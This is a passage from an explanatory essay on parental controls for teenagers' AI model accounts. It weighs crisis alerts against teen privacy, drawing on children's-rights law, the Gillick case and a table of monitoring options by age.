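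Some parents are the danger, or part of it, like the abusive father in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test. Others may punish the teenager or take away the phone that connects her to her friends. A brief alert leaves out what was said, so a frightened parent may start by interrogating her. Without good human review, most alerts about rare dangers are likely to be false alarms, and from a false alarm the teenager learns that an innocent story or a bad mood can reach her parents. Hawk's findings give some reason to expect her to be more secretive afterwards.

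Alerts may also give parents false reassurance. A mother who believes ChatGPT will alert her if anything is wrong may ask her child fewer questions, although the Swedish research suggests that parents learn most from conversation.

### What the disagreement depends on

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 teenagers with linked accounts would tell an assistant about a suicidal crisis if they were sure their parents would never find out. With alerts, 30 say nothing or go to another service. The system detects the crisis in half of the 70 who still tell the assistant, so the parents of 35 teenagers find out. Whether this is better than having no alerts depends on how much good those parents do and how much the 30 teenagers who didn't tell the assistant lose by not getting its answer.

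The case for alerts is stronger if assistants are bad at helping someone in crisis, because those 30 then lose less. If assistants become good at persuading teenagers to seek help, keeping them talking will matter more. The balance also depends on how many teenagers go quiet, which nobody has measured. The clinic figures can't be used as an estimate, because a girl who wants contraceptives and a boy who half hopes somebody will stop him have very different reasons to avoid their parents.

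The case for alerts seems stronger when a life is in immediate danger, since the harm is irreversible and a parent can often help within the hour. It weakens quickly as the subject becomes less urgent. An alert about sexuality, contraception or ordinary sadness would have most of the same drawbacks, and the parent would seldom need to act that night.

### Who should hold which control, and at what age

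Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, parents have the right and duty to guide a child in keeping with the child's "evolving capacities", so their authority shrinks as the child matures. The child also has rights to privacy and to information. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it. In General Comment 25 (2021), the UN committee that oversees the Convention applied it to digital life and wrote that parents' monitoring should be "proportionate and in accordance with the child's evolving capacities". The committee warned that careless monitoring may keep a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. It also said children shouldn't need a parent's consent to use online counselling. Some teenagers use ChatGPT for counselling, although it isn't a counselling service.

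Since the *Gillick* case of 1985, English law has allowed a doctor to give contraceptive advice to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge if she understands enough to decide for herself. A doctor can judge this by talking to her, but an AI company with millions of accounts can't judge it reliably, so it has to use age and leave the adjustments to people who know the child. Parents already adjust their supervision to a teenager's behaviour, school performance and friends as well as age, according to *Parenting with Care & Promoting Independence*, a Kantar report for Google.

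Between reading everything and knowing nothing, parents have several options.

| What the parent receives | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | The parent can judge the context | The child has no private place to ask |
| A written summary of the chats | Less intrusive, quick to read | May misrepresent the chat or reveal a secret |
| A list of broad topics | Gives a reason to start a conversation | Too vague to show danger |
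| Emergency alerts only | Leaves ordinary questions private | Misses slow-building problems |
| Nothing | The teenager can speak freely | The parent can't help in a crisis |

Ghosh's team recommended something like the middle rows of the table after reading the children's reviews. A parent might see whom a teenager talks to and how often, and would have to ask her about the rest. That works less well with an assistant. A parent learns almost nothing from "Talked to ChatGPT 40 times", while a summary by subject may reveal the one thing the teenager wanted to keep private. A company could reduce that risk by leaving sexual health, sexuality and family conflict out of routine summaries.

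No study has tested which controls suit which age, but the evidence supports a rough progression. Parents of a child under 13 can reasonably choose the service, set the hours and read the conversations, if the child knows they are doing so. From 13 to 15, parents still have good reason to control hours and features and to receive emergency alerts, but routinely reading conversations is harder to justify because teenagers need to be able to ask about their bodies and families in private. At 16 and 17, teenagers could control most settings themselves, with parents alerted only when a life is in danger. Older teenagers could also name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive alerts if home isn't safe. Younger children may need this even more, but someone would have to check that the adult is trustworthy.

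A family could also widen a parent's access temporarily. Driscoll and colleagues suggest making privacy the default and requiring parents to give a purpose and a time limit for seeing more. An alert would lead to a short talk between parent and child. If the parent then needed to see more, the service would tell the child what had changed, and the parent's access would shrink again once the problem had passed. This would suit a parent who has just learned that a daughter is hiding an eating disorder and needs to follow what happens only over the next month.

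All of these arrangements require the teenager to know what gets shared. Secret monitoring might catch more at first, because the teenager wouldn't be on guard, but it would probably stop working once the parent acted on what it found. When the accounts are linked, a company could show the teenager a sample alert, with examples of what would and wouldn't trigger one. The girl wondering about a missed period would then know she can ask about it without triggering an alert.
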